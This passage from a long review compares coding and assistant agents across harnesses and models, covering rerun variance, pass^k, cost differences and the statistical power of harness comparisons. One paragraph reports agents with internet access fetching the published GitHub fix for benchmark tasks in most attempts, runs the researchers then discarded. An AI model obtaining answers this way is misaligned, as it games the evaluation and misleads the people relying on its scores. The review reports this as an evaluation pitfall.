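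A large interaction also moves the ratio towards 1. With a harness effect of 1 and a model effect of 4, the ratio is 0.25 if there is no interaction and 0.875 if the interaction is 20. The ratio depends on the choice of models too. On one set of tasks, *MedicalHarness* found a ratio of 0.64 with five models and 1.45 with three of those five.

The result shows that Zhang and colleagues state their thesis inconsistently. When they introduce the three-part division, they claim that the harness effect and the interaction together exceed the model effect. But their condition for refuting the thesis compares average MV with average HV, which in a balanced experiment is equivalent to comparing the model effect with the harness effect alone. In the last column of the table, the harness effect and interaction add up to 18, more than the model effect of 16, so the thesis holds. But average MV is 25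 and average HV is 18, so the same scores also meet the condition for refuting it.

The refutation condition tests whether the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model on average. The other condition tests whether the harness and its interaction with the model together account for more variance than the model alone, which favors the harness. Counting the interaction toward the model instead would be just as reasonable, and in the last column it would give the model 25 and the harness 9.

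## How much an unchanged agent varies from run to run

The same pairing of model and harness scores differently from run to run, but Zhang and colleagues' equation divides the variance only into model, harness and interaction. If an experimenter runs each pairing only once, the variation between runs ends up in those three terms, and a lucky run can make a model look well suited to its harness.

### Why identical runs diverge

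A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so two runs with the same prompt should be identical.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes differences between runs of an unchanged agent partly to how servers do arithmetic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. Tools also add variation, because a web search may return new results and a slow command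 may push a run past its time limit.

*ContractBench* (2026) removes much of this variation with a simulated clock, fixed random seeds and temperature zero. Of its 733 model-task pairs, 86.6% gave the same result in all three runs. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks, mainly ones where the agent had to decide when to act.

Once two runs differ by one token, the model continues from a different history in each. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B worked on a Django bug at temperature zero, and two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then proposed searching for a particular class, while the second proposed checking the source code. The first searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

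The example doesn't prove that the early difference decided the outcome, since the runs could have diverged again at any later step. A developer could check by forking both runs after their first command and rerunning each branch many times.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared tool calls instead of tokens. Six models attempted 19 short tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. When requests were vague, the similarity of arguments fell to 0.52. In 60% of cases the first difference appeared within two steps, but most tasks took only two or three calls, so it could hardly have appeared much later.

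### How far the scores spread

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They repeated each of the 12 setups ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between a setup's best and worst run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. (The paper's abstract puts them above 1.5 even at temperature zero, which is true of three of the six setups at that temperature.)

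With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than two points about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement, a researcher needs about nine runs of each agent, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Comparisons on a single task can need even more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it would take 39 to 113 runs to tell apart the coding agents it tested with one model.

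Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread in any of the six pairings of model and harness. In one pairing, the median point where runs first differed moved from the 5th token to the 56th, but the average score also fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The strongest of these setups solved about 64% of the tasks, well below what current models solve. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code three times on 45 of the benchmark's hardest tasks, and it solved 36, 37 and 36 of them.

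### Stable totals and unstable tasks

An agent's total score can stay almost the same from run to run while its results on individual tasks change, because most of the gains and losses cancel out over many tasks. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times in 2024, its score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), the average scores of three identical Codex runs differed by at most 0.4 points, while the score on an individual task moved by 5.9 points on average.

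The variation that remains depends on how many tasks are uncertain. If the agent solves task *t* with probability *pₜ*, independently of the other tasks, the standard deviation of its score over *T* tasks is

SD = √(Σ *pₜ*(1 − *pₜ*)) / *T*

A task that the agent always or never solves adds nothing to the variation in its score between runs, and a task it solves half the time adds the most. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Its score, based on four attempts per task, had a standard deviation of 1.01 points. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the standard deviation would have been 1.75 points.

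The formula also relates the spread to Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency: *C* = 1 − 4*T*·SD². On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to a consistency of about 0.55, and the range Bjarnason and colleagues found corresponds to values from 0.90 down to 0.35. Results on individual tasks can therefore be very inconsistent even when the total varies by only a point or two.

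Fewer tasks look stable when you run each one more times. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row, which would make the task look stable. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran database tasks three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93% of them, and two other models did so on 78% to 79%. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran each of 200 customer-service tasks 50 times, and between 94 and 123 of them had mixed outcomes, depending on the model. The tasks were different, but the extra runs probably account for some of the higher rate of mixed outcomes.

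Srinivasan (2026) divided the variance in outcomes among its sources. According to Liu and Han, the agent's main effect explained under 3% of the variance, and the interaction between agent and task explained 7% to 23%. Agents therefore differed more in which tasks they solved than in how many they solved.

The 3% can reflect a large gap between agents, because a single attempt either passes or fails and outcomes therefore vary widely whichever agent makes it. If one agent solves 58% of tasks and another solves 42%, that 16-point gap accounts for only 2.6% of the variance in their outcomes. The interaction between agent and task has a more practical consequence, because it can change the rankings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that a task can alter the agents' order if it favours one of them, but not if it is equally hard for all. A different agent may therefore be best for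 a buyer whose work differs from the benchmark.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) varied the model, the budget and the information given to the agent on four tasks. Differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 53.9% of the variance in scores. For 42% of the configurations, the agent finished the task in some runs but not in others.

### What pass@1 hides

Suppose an agent has a pass@1 of 60%. If it has a 60% chance of solving each task, its pass^4, the chance of solving a task four times in a row, is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If it always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^4 is 60%. Real agents fall in between, as the table shows (all figures are percentages).

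| Agent and benchmark | Attempts (*k*) | pass@1 | pass^k if every task were equally likely | Measured pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5 | 10.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4-based agents, τ-bench | 8 | 60 | 1.7 | 25 |

The first two rows come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The third is a 2024 result quoted in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). *Beyond Accuracy* labels it pass@8, but the success rate falls as attempts are added, so it must be pass^8.

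The share of tasks that Devstral-2 solved in all five runs was about three quarters of its pass@1 score. For DeepSWE-preview, it was less than half. Even when an agent has a high pass^k, a user can't know in advance which tasks it will solve reliably and has to learn that from repeated work of the same kind.

### Consistency when the harness changes

Researchers have proposed several definitions of reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) adopts the definition from a 1990 engineering standard, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between reruns of the same task. It would be about 0.66 for the small coding agent with 35 uncertain tasks. The intraclass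 correlation depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, so comparing two agents fairly requires running them on the same tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their own metrics to 15 models, running each task five times. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The study used one harness per benchmark, so it couldn't measure the harness's effect.

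A few experiments varied the harness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied more between runs in R2E-Gym than in the simpler nano-agent in all six comparisons, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.8 points in R2E-Gym and 0.7 to 1.6 in nano-agent. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but six differences in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in 32. In R2E-Gym at temperature zero, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks on a single attempt but about 60% at least once in five attempts, so it could solve many tasks that it usually failed.

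Other comparisons are less clear. Amini and colleagues' customer-service agent had a lower pass^4 in CrewAI than in AutoGen, but its pass@1 was also lower. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), adding a memory component to the harness never improved reliability on long tasks and reduced it for six of ten models.

### Whether fixed control flow narrows outcomes or only paths

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, directly tested fixed control flow on two tasks: calculating expected losses on twelve loans and classifying ten clauses of a contract. In the fixed version, a program took the agent through four stages in order, allowed one tool per stage, and checked each output. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs whose complete record matched the most common record for that setup.

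| Task | Model | Free agent | Fixed flow | Fixed flow and fixed plan format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 91 | 93 | 98 |
| Contract | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 68 | 100 |
| Loans | Gemma-3-27B | 42 | 55 | 100 |
| Contract | Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 38 | 100 |

Fixing the flow significantly raised the percentage in one case and lowered it in two. Dhage found that the tools, stages and outputs were already almost identical from run to run, even for the free agent. Most differences were in how the model worded its plan, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

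Dhage then made the model write its plan in a fixed format, and the harness logged a standard version of the plan instead of the model's own text. The last column shows the results, but some of the improvement comes from how the plan was logged, not from a change in the agent's behaviour. Task success was between 97% and 100% with and without the fixed flow, so the tasks were too easy to show whether the flow makes outcomes more repeatable. Dhage also describes an earlier system, R-LAM, whose fixed ordering removed all variation in the path on one scientific workflow without changing accuracy.

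Agents might still get better results if their paths varied less. In Yagubyan's experiment, agents with consistent tool sequences were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Consistency in the tool arguments made no detectable difference. But a hard or vague task can cause an agent both to vary its sequence and to fail, so forcing it to use the same sequence might not help.

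ARTIC, a workflow compiler by Xu and colleagues, greatly improved consistency, which is better evidence that fixing the order of steps affects outcomes. However, ARTIC does more than fix the order, and it also raised the success rate, which by itself can leave less room for variation. The fixed order may therefore explain only part of the gain in consistency.

Reddy and colleagues made outcomes more repeatable without fixing the order of the agent's steps. Their checks on airline bookings blocked one common mistake, which more than tripled the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini solved in all five attempts. The proportional gain in its pass@1 was much smaller.

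Fixed code can also make an error more repeatable. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had AI systems build harnesses for GPT-5.4 mini several times. The largest differences between builds came from harnesses that solved the tasks with fixed rules, where a single logic error could lower the score on a whole benchmark by tens of points. Harnesses made only of prompts usually varied less from build to build but also improved the scores less.

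## Experiments that swap the harness and keep the model

An unchanged agent's score can move by several points from one run to the next, so a harness swap matters only if it changes the results more than a rerun does. Most experiments include only one run of each pairing of model and harness, which rules out that comparison. Liu and Han reran unchanged pairings and compared the differences between those runs with the differences from swapping the harness.

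### Swaps measured against reruns

Liu and Han tested three harnesses as their developers ship them. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and never shortens the history. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, a long system prompt and automatic compaction. Liu and Han ran seven models in all three harnesses, six from Chinese developers plus Claude Opus 5.5. They split the tasks from SWE-bench Verified into 45 hard ones, rated as at least an hour's work, and 447 easier ones. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the easier ones.

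The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. They passed 96% of the scored attempts in which they fetched the fix, so Liu and Han discarded those runs. If agents can look up the answer, a harness comparison may partly measure how easily each harness lets them find it.

The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run. (Two runs with Qwen3.8-27B lost one or two tasks to technical faults.)

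| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 19, 20 | 17, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 21, 23 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |

Each harness has the highest average for two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' averages across all seven models differ by at most 1.5 points.

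Totals can hide changes on individual tasks, so Liu and Han also calculated a flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs. On the hard tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for both reruns and harness swaps, but 26% when they kept the harness and swapped the model. The source files that the agents edited also differed most after a model swap. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two attempts at a task scored 0.80 after a rerun, 0.79 after a harness swap and 0.74 after a model swap.

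A harness might still be reliably better than others at certain tasks. If so, tasks that only Claude Code solves in the first round should tend to be tasks that only Claude Code solves in the second. Liu and Han found 12 cases in which exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each round. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and the harness that solved it changed in seven. When they compared two models in the same way, the same model solved the task both times in 10 of 15 cases. These samples are small, but they give no sign that particular harnesses are reliably better at particular tasks.

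The 447 easier tasks allow a firmer conclusion, because an experiment with enough tasks can rule out a large difference rather than just fail to find one. Liu and Han checked whether the 90% interval around each difference lay within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. For eight of the twelve comparisons (four models and three pairs of harnesses), it lay within 5 points. The exceptions all involved OpenCode with one of the Qwen models. Claude Code attaches the longest fixed text to each step and mini-SWE-agent the shortest, yet they differed by only 0.2 points on average over the four models, and the interval lay within 2 points of zero.

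Claude Opus 5.5 is the most favourable case for Claude Code, since both come from Anthropic. The model completed the same 391 easier tasks in all three harnesses, and the outcome was identical on 373 of them. Claude Code led by about 2 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 4. The model solved 93% to 95% of these tasks in every harness, which left little room for a bigger lead.

### Why 45 tasks cannot settle a small difference

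Two runs on the 45 hard tasks typically disagree on about six. The other 39 don't help to show which harness is better, since both runs had the same result on them. If the harnesses are equally good, each of the six disagreements is like a coin toss, and the probability that all six favour the same harness is

2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%

To pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, one harness would therefore have to win by six tasks, or 13 points, without losing any, and even that result only just passes. With a split of five to one, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance is 22%.

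Liu and Han calculate that a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. On the 447 easier tasks, two runs give different results on about 63, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 5 points.

A single run can give a misleading comparison of harnesses. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more of the hard tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 points, but in the second run all three harnesses solved 24 each. Results also varied on the larger set of tasks, where the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

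Vats and Golev (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They tested two models once each in three open-source harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 terminal tasks. The harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points. The interval around the 8-point gap ran from 0 to 18 points, so the result is consistent with either a large harness effect or none.

### Pairings that break the pattern

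Some pairings of model and harness do perform differently. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the easier tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. These gaps of 8 to 9 points are larger than the smallest difference detectable on these tasks, which is 5 points.

The likely cause is OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response, which Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached in the middle of its reasoning. Claude Code also cut off responses, in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended there. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue, and the limit ended 34 of its attempts. Of those, 33 failed, and in 32 the agent had not changed any files.

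When Liu and Han excluded tasks on which either harness had stopped at a limit or failed because of a technical fault, OpenCode's deficit fell from 7.9 to 3.4 points against Claude Code and from 9.2 to 4.6 points against mini-SWE-agent. Cut-off responses therefore seem to explain about half of the deficit.

They also tried two repairs. Raising the limit increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode raised success on 41 affected tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, also not significant. They had chosen these tasks because an earlier attempt had ended at the limit or with no files changed, but the added prompt came into play in only 15% of the new attempts. The prompt therefore had few chances to help, and the test neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

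OpenCode was the best harness with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It solved 27 of the hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, a lead of 14 percentage points. Luck probably exaggerates this lead, since it is the largest of 21 differences on those tasks, and OpenCode led by under 2 points on the easier tasks. But OpenCode's performance relative to the other harnesses varied across the seven models more than chance would explain. A developer would choose OpenCode after testing it only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but reject it after testing it only with Qwen3.8-27B.

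### What a swap does to the cost

Harnesses with similar scores can have very different costs. The table gives the average cost per attempt at list prices. Where there are two figures, they come from two runs.

| Model and tasks | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.56, 0.52 | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 3.2, 4.0 |
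| HY4-Preview, hard (yuan) | 2.41, 1.63 | 2.86, 2.42 | 4.13, 3.20 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard (yuan) | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, easier (yuan) | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.148 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard (dollars) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.08 |

The differences in cost were more stable than the differences in score. The harnesses ranked in the same order by cost in both runs with GLM-5.3-Flash and in both runs with HY4-Preview. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the extra spending brought no detectable gain in success.

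The cost depends on the fixed text that the harness sends with every step, the material it keeps in the history, and the number of steps the model takes. The fixed text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code also appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the history. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took a similar number of steps, so Claude Code's longer prompts made it more expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code averaged 104. Mini-SWE-agent's history grew with each step, and it used the most tokens of the three harnesses. A developer therefore can't predict which harness will be cheapest from the length of its system prompt.

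Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. They took the token counts from each harness's own reports, which may not count the same things. Their figures imply that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, including the system prompt and the history. That is less than mini-SWE-agent's fixed text alone, even though they describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that loads the list of project files in advance. Goose's total therefore probably leaves out much of the text it sent. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap, but they also equate the gap with a 40-fold difference in spending, which the data don't support.

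The results on how the harnesses fail are more useful. With both models, Goose tended to stop without a solution when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. OpenCode had no turn limit in this experiment, which partly explains its timeouts. Users who supervise an agent may care about these differences even when the success rates are equal.

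imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research institute, gives a more believable figure for cost. Among popular harnesses, the choice had less effect on success than imec expected, but the combination of harness and model could double the cost of a solved coding task, from $0.35 to $0.70.

### Native and neutral harnesses on private tasks

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that harness developers may have tuned their products on them. Arjmandi avoided this by using private tasks from four of a company's codebases, along with programming-contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex. Both models also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness built on LangGraph. Each model-harness pairing attempted the same 80 tasks twice.

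Neither native harness clearly outperformed deepagents. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its native harness than in deepagents, with a 95% interval from 10 points lower to 7.5 higher. GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in its native harness, with an interval from 4.4 lower to 6.9 higher. Both intervals include differences large enough to matter to a buyer. Arjmandi deliberately included many tasks on which the two native agents had disagreed in an earlier screening run, so the averages apply to that selection and not to coding work in general.

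For Opus, the small average difference combines two larger ones in opposite directions. The native harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from company codebases and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems, where it had nine more successes in 38 attempts. Arjmandi chose this division of the tasks after seeing the results. If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand, but that calculation doesn't allow for the other divisions Arjmandi could have tried. The pattern did not recur with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

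The harnesses differed more clearly in how often they finished in time. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded the code as it stood. With Opus, the native harness reached the limit once, while deepagents reached it in 32 of 160 runs, 11 of which already contained a correct solution. Over the whole study, which included two cheaper models, 81 runs reached the limit, and 22 of them already contained a correct solution.

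If runs that were stopped at the limit counted as failures, deepagents' score with Opus would fall from 50.0% to 43.1%. The native harness would then lead by 5.6 points with Opus and by about 3 points with GPT-5.5. Which harness looks better therefore depends on whether correct work counts when the agent hasn't stopped. An automatic grader can accept that work, but a user waiting for the agent to report back doesn't know it is ready. deepagents also took about 50% longer on the runs it completed. Based on recorded usage, each solved task cost 1.2 times as much in deepagents with GPT-5.5 and 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with Opus, but missing usage records make it uncertain which harness costs less with Opus.

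### Everyday tasks in five harnesses

ShellBench tests personal assistants on 100 tasks such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. An agent typically has to search nearly 200 files, some outdated or contradictory, and it passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the first results in November, covering 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 runs.

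Eleven of the models ran in all five harnesses. Averaged over those models, Claude Code scored 42.9% and the other four scored between 45.0% and 45.2%. The OpenClaw Foundation, which publishes ShellBench, also makes OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. Pi scored highest, and OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex were almost level with it, so there is no sign that the benchmark favours OpenClaw.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 runs. Across the 18 models run in all five harnesses, the harness averages range from 42.2% to 44.7%, but their order has changed. Codex fell from almost level with the leaders to last place, partly because two of the new models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash, scored about ten points lower in Codex than their own averages. Adding models can therefore be enough to change a ranking of harnesses.

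A single model's scores vary across harnesses much more than these averages suggest. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness is 8.3 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56.0% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. The cheaper Muse Wonder scored highest in Claude Code, at 42.4%. Upgrading from Muse Wonder to the Full version would raise the score by 15 points in Pi but lower it by 4 in Claude Code.

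Reruns can't account for gaps of this size. Each score averages 900 attempts, made up of three attempts per task at each of three settings for the model's reasoning effort. In 33.4% of these groups of three, some attempts passed and others failed. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is 3*p*(1 − *p*), so *p*(1 − *p*) averages 0.111. The standard deviation of a score from rerun to rerun is then about

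√(0.111 / 900) = 1.1 points

ShellBench is much better than 45 coding tasks at showing that particular pairings differ.

The scores of the eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI provide a second test of native harnesses. Five scored higher in their developer's own harness than their average in the three neutral harnesses, and three scored lower. Overall, the eight averaged 0.3 points lower in their developer's harness, which agrees with Arjmandi's finding of no average advantage. OpenAI's five models all scored lower in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, than in the neutral harnesses, by 6.5 points on average.

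The causes of these gaps are unknown, and some may reflect what agents left out of their answers more than what they could do. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right venue, but 518 failed only because the answer did not name the required source files. A harness whose prompt asks for brief answers could lose points this way. GPT-6.1 Sol running in Pi judged most tasks, though both the model and the harness were also being tested. This judge agreed with human graders on about 90% of the individual requirements the humans checked.

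### Experiments with large harness effects

Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness often matters more than the model. To test this, they paired each of three models with each of three harnesses they had built for the experiment. The minimal harness sends the whole history and doesn't retry failed tools or check the result. The improved one compresses the history, offers fewer tools and retries after errors. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. They ran each pairing twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average percentage solved.

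| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Switching from the minimal to the full harness raised the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model in a fixed harness changed it by at most 5 points. The harnesses ranked in the same order for every model, unlike in Liu and Han's experiment.

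Zhang and colleagues also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, which is the highest number possible. Two models can be in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must agree, and each pair of models can reverse in at most two of its three comparisons. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts. The reversals mainly show that the three models were nearly tied, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose them.

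The two runs of each pairing were surprisingly close, never differing by more than one task. Even at the smallest spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs over 100 tasks would differ by two or more tasks about half the time. The two runs therefore probably understate ordinary rerun noise, but the harness effect is still larger than that noise.

Dividing the variance into model, harness and interaction shows how this grid differs from ShellBench. In the table, the interaction includes rerun noise.

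| | Purpose-built harnesses, 3 models | ShellBench, 18 models | ShellBench, 5 best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model effect | 0.6 | 209.7 | 2.5 |
| Harness effect | 16.7 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Average HV | 18.5 | 13.0 | 10.5 |
| Average MV | 2.4 | 221.9 | 7.8 |

In Zhang and colleagues' grid, nearly all the variance comes from harnesses that are better or worse for every model. Across 18 models on ShellBench, by contrast, the harness effect is tiny, and the interaction between harness and model is fifteen times as large. With so large an interaction, a random selection of 18 models would produce differences between the harness averages about as large as those observed, even if no harness were better overall.

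Among ShellBench's five best models, average HV exceeds average MV, so the claim passes Zhang and colleagues' test. But these five models have similar scores, which favours the claim. Much of the harness effect also comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which averaged 56.5% with these models, while the other harnesses averaged 60.8% to 63.3%. Four of the five models come from Anthropic's competitors.

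Two other benchmarks, both cited by Liu and Han, show even larger differences. In Harness-Bench (Yao and colleagues, 2026), the average scores of six harnesses running the same pool of models spanned 23.8 points. According to Arjmandi, the benchmark covered 106 tasks and 5,194 runs. That is exactly 49 runs per task, so each pairing of harness and model probably ran each task only once. Single runs are weak evidence for a difference of a few points, but noise could not plausibly produce a gap this large between scores averaged over several models.

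Claw-SWE-bench (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw and similar assistants on 350 coding problems. With the model fixed, the best and worst of five harnesses scored 27.4 points apart, almost as much as the 29.4 points between the best and worst of nine models in OpenClaw. But scores also depended on the adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark, for example by passing the task to the harness and collecting its changes to the files. Using the same model, OpenClaw scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one, a difference about twice the gap between the best and worst harness.

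### Why the results disagree

A badly connected harness can look worse than it is. Claw-SWE-bench is the extreme case, but Liu and Han's experiment had the problem too. OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, which fails without internet access, so Liu and Han installed the program in advance. Without that step, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks with one Qwen model, although 45 tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the effect. A researcher who compared all three products without checking for such failures could have reported that gap as a weakness of OpenCode. Similar causes probably explain some of the spread in Claw-SWE-bench, and perhaps in Harness-Bench.

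Noise from single runs can produce a gap of 5 or even 10 points when the sample is 50 tasks and one model, as with HY4-Preview. But it can't explain a consistent gain across three models, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, or most of a 20-point spread between harness averages.

Tight limits better explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, who allowed 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per response. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, and two of their models averaged between 55 and 141 steps on the hard tasks, depending on the harness. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix and then failed because they ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. A harness that wastes fewer steps helps a lot when steps are scarce, but it may help less when the agent has plenty.

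Liu and Han illustrate this with finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Without a token budget, the three harnesses solved between 82.7% and 82.9% of the easier tasks. Liu and Han then counted an attempt as failed if it had written more than about 7,900 tokens, the median. Under this rule, Claude Code scored 53.5%, OpenCode 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent 33.7%. The calculation shows how a budget can turn a difference in token use into a difference in score, but because it was made after the runs, it can't show how the agents would have behaved under a real limit.

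The context window is another such limit. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B it overflowed the window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other harnesses solved only three of those 11, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway. The limit could matter much more with smaller windows.

The choice of models can change whether the model or the harness appears to matter more. In *MedicalHarness*, leaving out two of the five models reversed the result. In *Agents' Last Exam*, as Liu and Han summarize it, scores spanned 16.8 points across 12 models in one harness and 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model. Those ranges depend as much on which models were selected as on the harnesses.

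A model's strength relative to the task also limits how much the harness can change the score. GPT-5.5 solved all of Arjmandi's contest problems in both harnesses, and Claude Opus 5.5 was close to the maximum on the easier coding tasks in all three harnesses. A harness can raise or lower the score only on tasks that the model sometimes fails and sometimes solves. It can have a much larger effect on ShellBench, where even the best models fail more than a third of the time. Training matters too, because a model fine-tuned on runs from one harness usually gains less in others.

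Task type is the least settled of these explanations. Arjmandi found that different harnesses did better on two kinds of coding task, but only with one model and in an analysis chosen afterwards. Liu and Han tested non-coding tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. All three harnesses scored within 2 points of each other on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and on 150 data-analysis tasks Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Using non-coding tasks is therefore not enough to produce a clear difference between harnesses. ShellBench also requires agents to cite their sources, resolve contradictory records and avoid unsafe actions, and a harness's standing instructions could influence each of these behaviours. An experimenter could test this by giving all five harnesses the same instructions about sources and safety and measuring how much of the gap remains.

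## Experiments that change one part of the harness

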